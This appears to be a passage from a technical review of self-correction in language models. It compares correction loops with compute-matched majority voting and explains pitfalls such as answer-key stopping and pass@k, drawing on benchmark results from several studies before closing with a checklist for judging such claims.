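Reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one, but a model reads many tokens at once and writes them one at a time. Companies that sell access to models therefore usually charge less for reading. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, the simple loop costs the same as 4.6 fresh answers. The loop is also slower when the hardware can write several answers in parallel, since each correction can't start until the previous one is finished.

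A small corrector makes the comparison more favorable to correction. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes the draft and a 1.7-billion-parameter model writes the three corrections, the loop uses about as much arithmetic as 2.2 fresh answers from the larger model. Two fresh answers are a weak baseline, because a vote ties whenever they disagree. A small corrector may therefore be worthwhile even if a large one with the same flip rates is not.

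In an early comparison of this kind, Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and revise each other's answers. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Mirzaei compared seven methods against majority voting with equal compute, on 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. The table shows his results for Self-Refine with three rounds on Qwen2.5 models.

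| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Self-Refine scored the same as a single answer in five of the six cases and lower in the sixth. The vote beat it by 3.6 to 6.3 points, but only three of these differences were statistically significant after Mirzaei adjusted for testing several methods.

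Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the models wrote, which favours methods that reread their own work. He repeated the comparison with the tokens read included for one method, in which the model reads eight of its answers and picks the best. With the smallest model on GSM8K, that method then trailed voting by 9.1 points instead of 7.7.

Correction sometimes beats voting. *CoRefine* (2026) uses a model's confidence to decide when to stop refining. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT 2025, it scored 11.7 points higher than a vote over 20 answers, using almost the same number of tokens. In one comparison on AIME 2024, it scored 90.0% against 90.6% for the vote but used about 80% fewer tokens. A corrector can therefore be useful without improving accuracy if it reaches similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

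### Drafts from unseen generators

A fair comparison gives every corrector the same stored drafts, as in *ThinkTwice*'s cross-model test. At least one generator should come from a different model family and not have been used in training. The corrector should also answer each question without a draft, a control that Jiao and colleagues' tool-call experiments lacked.

In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested a repair model with generators it had not been trained with. They worked in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. At each point in a proof, the generator proposed several steps. When Lean rejected one, the 4-billion-parameter repair model used the error message to try to fix it. The table shows results on 1,990 theorems.

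| Steps proposed at each point | Repairs allowed per step | Theorems proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.1% | 30 s |
| 1 | 1 | 9.0% | 30 s |
| 3 | 0 | 20.9% | 55 s |
| 3 | 1 | 23.8% | 84 s |
| 5 | 0 | 29.9% | 116 s |
| 5 | 1 | 33.5% | 192 s |
| 8 | 0 | 34.8% | 201 s |
| 8 | 1 | 38.7% | 367 s |

The repair model clearly transferred to the new generator, adding two to four points for the same number of proposed steps. But repair took time. Five proposed steps with one repair took 192 seconds and proved 33.5% of the theorems, while eight steps without repair took 201 seconds and proved 34.8%. At similar running times, repair had a clear advantage only when the generator proposed a single step. The experiment has no run with more than eight steps to compare with the last row.

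In the last row, repair gained 83 theorems but also lost six, even though Lean never accepts a wrong proof. Each theorem had a ten-minute limit, and failed repairs used time that the search needed. On a second set of problems, with a weaker generator, repair nearly doubled the number of proofs and lost none.

### Gains that depend on the answer key

Oracle selection means using information that exists only in a benchmark, such as the reference answer, to decide when to stop correcting or which round to keep. Using Lean's checker or a contest's public tests does not count as oracle selection, because a deployed system can run them too.

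Huang and colleagues showed how much the results depend on using the answer key to decide when to stop correcting. They ran up to two rounds of correction, first using the key to stop as soon as an answer was right, then leaving the model to decide whether to keep its answer.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopped by the key | Two rounds without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
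| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, every gain became a loss. Random guessing could also have produced most of the 14-point gain on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, so a program that guesses among the remaining options whenever the key shows that an answer is wrong would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second. This would halve the errors and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

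A right-to-wrong rate of zero may mean that the answer key was used to choose which answers to correct. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), GPT-3.5 changed none of its right answers to hard maths problems to wrong ones when the key was used to choose which answers to regenerate, but it changed 4.5% of them when its own check was used instead.

Choosing the best round afterwards has the same effect as using the answer key to decide when to stop, but is less obvious. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images, to find an object from a description such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". They used supervised examples, then GRPO. The model draws a box around the object, sees the box on the image and corrects it twice. A box counts as right if the area it shares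 with the reference box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

The original model found 79.6% of the objects with a single box. An earlier version of the study kept whichever of the three boxes was closest to the reference, got 82.0%, and concluded that correction worked. Tripathy and Krishnan then rescored the same boxes with rules that a deployed system could use.

| How the system chooses a box | After supervised training | After GRPO as well |
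|---|---|---|
| Keep the first box | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Keep the last box | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Stop when the box barely moves | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Keep the box the model is most confident in | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Keep the box closest to the reference | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Keeping the first box, without iterating, was the best usable rule for both models. GRPO made correction less harmful, mostly because the model learned to change its boxes less. Keeping the closest box always scores at least as high as keeping the first, so even a loop that moved boxes at random would probably show a gain on this measure.

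The model's confidence in a box was a poor guide to whether the box was right, correlating only weakly (about 0.22) with its overlap with the correct box. In another test, Tripathy and Krishnan drew the correct box on the image instead of the model's own. The next box hardly improved, with average overlap rising from 0.67 to 0.68 for the GRPO model, so the model was barely using the box drawn on the image.

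The study covers one small model, 505 test images and two corrections, so it doesn't show that visual correction can't work. Tripathy and Krishnan recommend reporting three numbers, which are useful for any correction loop: the accuracy of the first answer, of the best usable rule, and of the best round chosen with the answer key. The developer should settle the list of rules before the test, since picking the best of many rules on the test questions also uses the answer key.

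### Why pass@k hides the problem of choosing

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, is a reasonable measure when a checker such as Lean can find the right answer among the k. Without such a checker, the user still needs one answer, and pass@k doesn't measure whether the system can pick a right one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the chosen answer.

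In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered each of 512 GSM8K questions 32 times. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 77.2% of the questions (pass@32), but a majority vote was right for only 45.5%, and a single answer was right 20.9% of the time. Choosing answers by their format alone gave 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

More samples do not necessarily close the gap. Suppose that, on the earlier question about numbers divisible by 3 or by 5, a model gives the correct answer, 47, in 30% of attempts and 53 in 50%. Its pass@8 is 94% (1 − 0.7⁸), but the vote usually returns 53, and more attempts make that more likely. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains more generally that pass@k is limited by what the model can produce, whereas a vote also needs the right answer to be the most common one.

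A corrector can therefore raise pass@k while lowering the accuracy of a single answer. Suppose a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so its accuracy and its pass@4 are both 50%. A corrector rewrites the answers so that every question has a 40% chance of being right. Pass@4 rises to 87%, but the accuracy of a single answer falls to 40%. Pass@4 scores, such as *ThinkTwice*'s, should appear alongside the accuracy of a single corrected answer.

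### When a vote absorbs harmful changes

The reverse can also happen, with single answers getting worse while the voted answer improves. Suppose a system writes eight answers to each of two questions. On the first question, six are right. Correction makes two of them wrong, but the four remaining right answers still win the vote because the four wrong answers all differ. On the second question, three answers are right, four agree on the same wrong number and one gives another wrong number. Correction changes one of the four to the right answer, which then wins by four votes to three. The total number of right answers has fallen from nine to eight, but the number of questions on which the voted answer is right has risen from one to two.

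This protection depends on the spoiled answers being different. If correction pushes several answers towards the same mistake, the vote will follow them.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in untrained models. The method generates eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of correction and takes a vote. The paper defines recovery as a round turning a wrong vote right, and regression as a round turning a right vote wrong. It also counts flips in single answers. The eight answers still disagreed after the last round on 80% to 97% of questions.

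For some models and rounds, the correction step made more correct answers wrong than it fixed, even though the final vote was more accurate than a vote over uncorrected answers. In one published example, a geometry problem whose answer is 28°, one of the eight solutions was correct after the second and third rounds but ended at 112°. The vote was still correct because five solutions ended at 28°.

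Voting may not be the whole explanation. In each round, the model continues or rewrites its solution, criticises it and then corrects it. The single-answer flips compare answers just before and just after the correction, so they leave out any improvement from the rewrite, which gives the model another chance to solve the problem.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Vote over eight answers | Vote after four rounds of correction |
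|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |

The corrected system writes 104 outputs for each question and the vote only eight, so despite the title, these figures do not compare refining with resampling at equal computation. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but that doesn't show what 96 more fresh answers would have achieved.

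The largest gain from correction, which raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH-500, is doubtful for another reason. In Mirzaei's experiments, the instruction-tuned model of the same size also reached 58.0% on 150 of these problems, using a vote over eight answers and no correction. The model versions and prompts may differ, but correction may mostly have made up for poor first answers.

A follow-up, *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), provides the missing comparison by giving correction and voting the same amount of computation for each question, counting every token read or written. Its method revises an answer until the model reproduces it word for word, then uses the remaining computation for a fresh answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method tied with plain voting on three of five maths benchmarks and scored lower on the other two, by up to 7.3 points.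 Revision improved single answers by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but it used so much computation that the method collected only about a sixth as many votes as plain voting.

Replacing finished answers with new ones also worked better than continuing to revise. On MATH-500, the full method scored 84.6%, while a version that only kept revising its first four answers scored 81.5%. Plain voting also scored 84.6%.

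The new method was faster than voting with the same computation and accuracy. On one GPU, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question on part of MATH-500, compared with 176.5 for voting. It is faster because the model can check a repeated passage in large blocks instead of writing it again token by token. But when both methods had the same time limit, voting reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation.

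None of these models had been trained to correct. A trained corrector with a higher wrong-to-right rate could change the result, so it needs the same test.

### RefineBench and the value of being told what is wrong

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it can't serve as the baseline for essays or legal arguments. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers such tasks as well as problems with exact answers. Its 1,000 problems span 11 domains, including maths, law and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer satisfies them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the items and found 96% of those appropriate.

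A model has five turns, one for a first answer and up to four for revisions. In unaided refinement, the model must decide what to change and when to stop. In guided refinement, each new prompt lists the checklist items that the last answer failed. The table shows the share of problems on which the answer satisfied every checklist item.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, guided |
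|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points on average without help, although Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law. The scoring is strict enough that an answer that goes from five satisfied items to nine still fails, so unaided revision may improve answers more than these figures suggest.

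Guided refinement measures whether a model can act on accurate, specific feedback, such as a user who knows exactly what is missing might give. It does not measure whether the model can find faults itself or would leave a good answer alone. The feedback comes from the same checklist used to grade the result, so the model receives oracle assistance, and guided scores do not predict how well it would refine its answers without that help.

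Two further tests separate the ability to find faults from the ability to fix them. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without saying which items it had failed, its score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% in one revision and to 75.8% by the fifth turn. When they gave models feedback on only half the items, the models fixed most of the faults they were told about but few of the others.

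These results suggest that the models mostly didn't know what the answer should contain, which is not quite the same as failing to notice mistakes. Some checklist items may be impossible for a reasonable reader to guess from the question. As with Huang and colleagues' writing task, there is no comparison with a first answer written with the checklist in the prompt. If that answer scored close to 75%, the gain would come from better instructions and not from revision.

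### Small models and easy benchmarks

Many of the training studies use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and test them on GSM8K, MATH or AIME, which the strongest models have largely solved. If 98% of drafts are correct, repairing half of the errors raises accuracy by only one percentage point, or five problems on MATH-500.

Exceptions include SCoRe, which trained a Gemini model, and work by Li and colleagues, who trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair olympiad proofs. But no published study appears to isolate the effect of correction training in the strongest models of late 2026. That would require versions of the same model with and without the training, which usually only the company that built the model could produce.

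Recent tests of large models measure correction but don't show where the ability came from. *AhaPro* (2026) tracks whether models change their minds while reasoning about Chinese picture puzzles. Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 20 of its 203 wrong initial answers but changed 4 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of 5.4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99, not counting one correction between two nearly identical phrases, and had no net gain.

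*AstroAlertBench* (2026) gave models a second pass at classifying 35 astronomical events. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 did some of both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did neither. The Claude result is promising, but the sample is small. Even if all 35 first answers had been right, seeing none become wrong would be compatible with a true right-to-wrong rate of 8%.

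### A checklist for reading a claim

- Did the first answers get the same instructions and length limit as the corrections, and is their accuracy close to what others report for that model?
- Does the paper give both flip rates, with the number of right and wrong drafts behind them?
- How many fresh answers would the loop's computation buy, counting tokens read, critiques and the size of each model? Does correction beat a vote over that many?
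- Could a deployed system choose the same answer at the same point? Look for phrases such as "best round", and for a right-to-wrong rate of exactly zero.
- Is the score the accuracy of one delivered answer, or pass@k?
- Did the corrector work on drafts from a generator outside its training, and how well does it answer with no draft?
- If the corrector received feedback, where would that feedback come from in use?
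- Is the gain larger than its standard error, and does it appear on more than one benchmark?
- If a judge model did the scoring, did a different judge guide the corrections?
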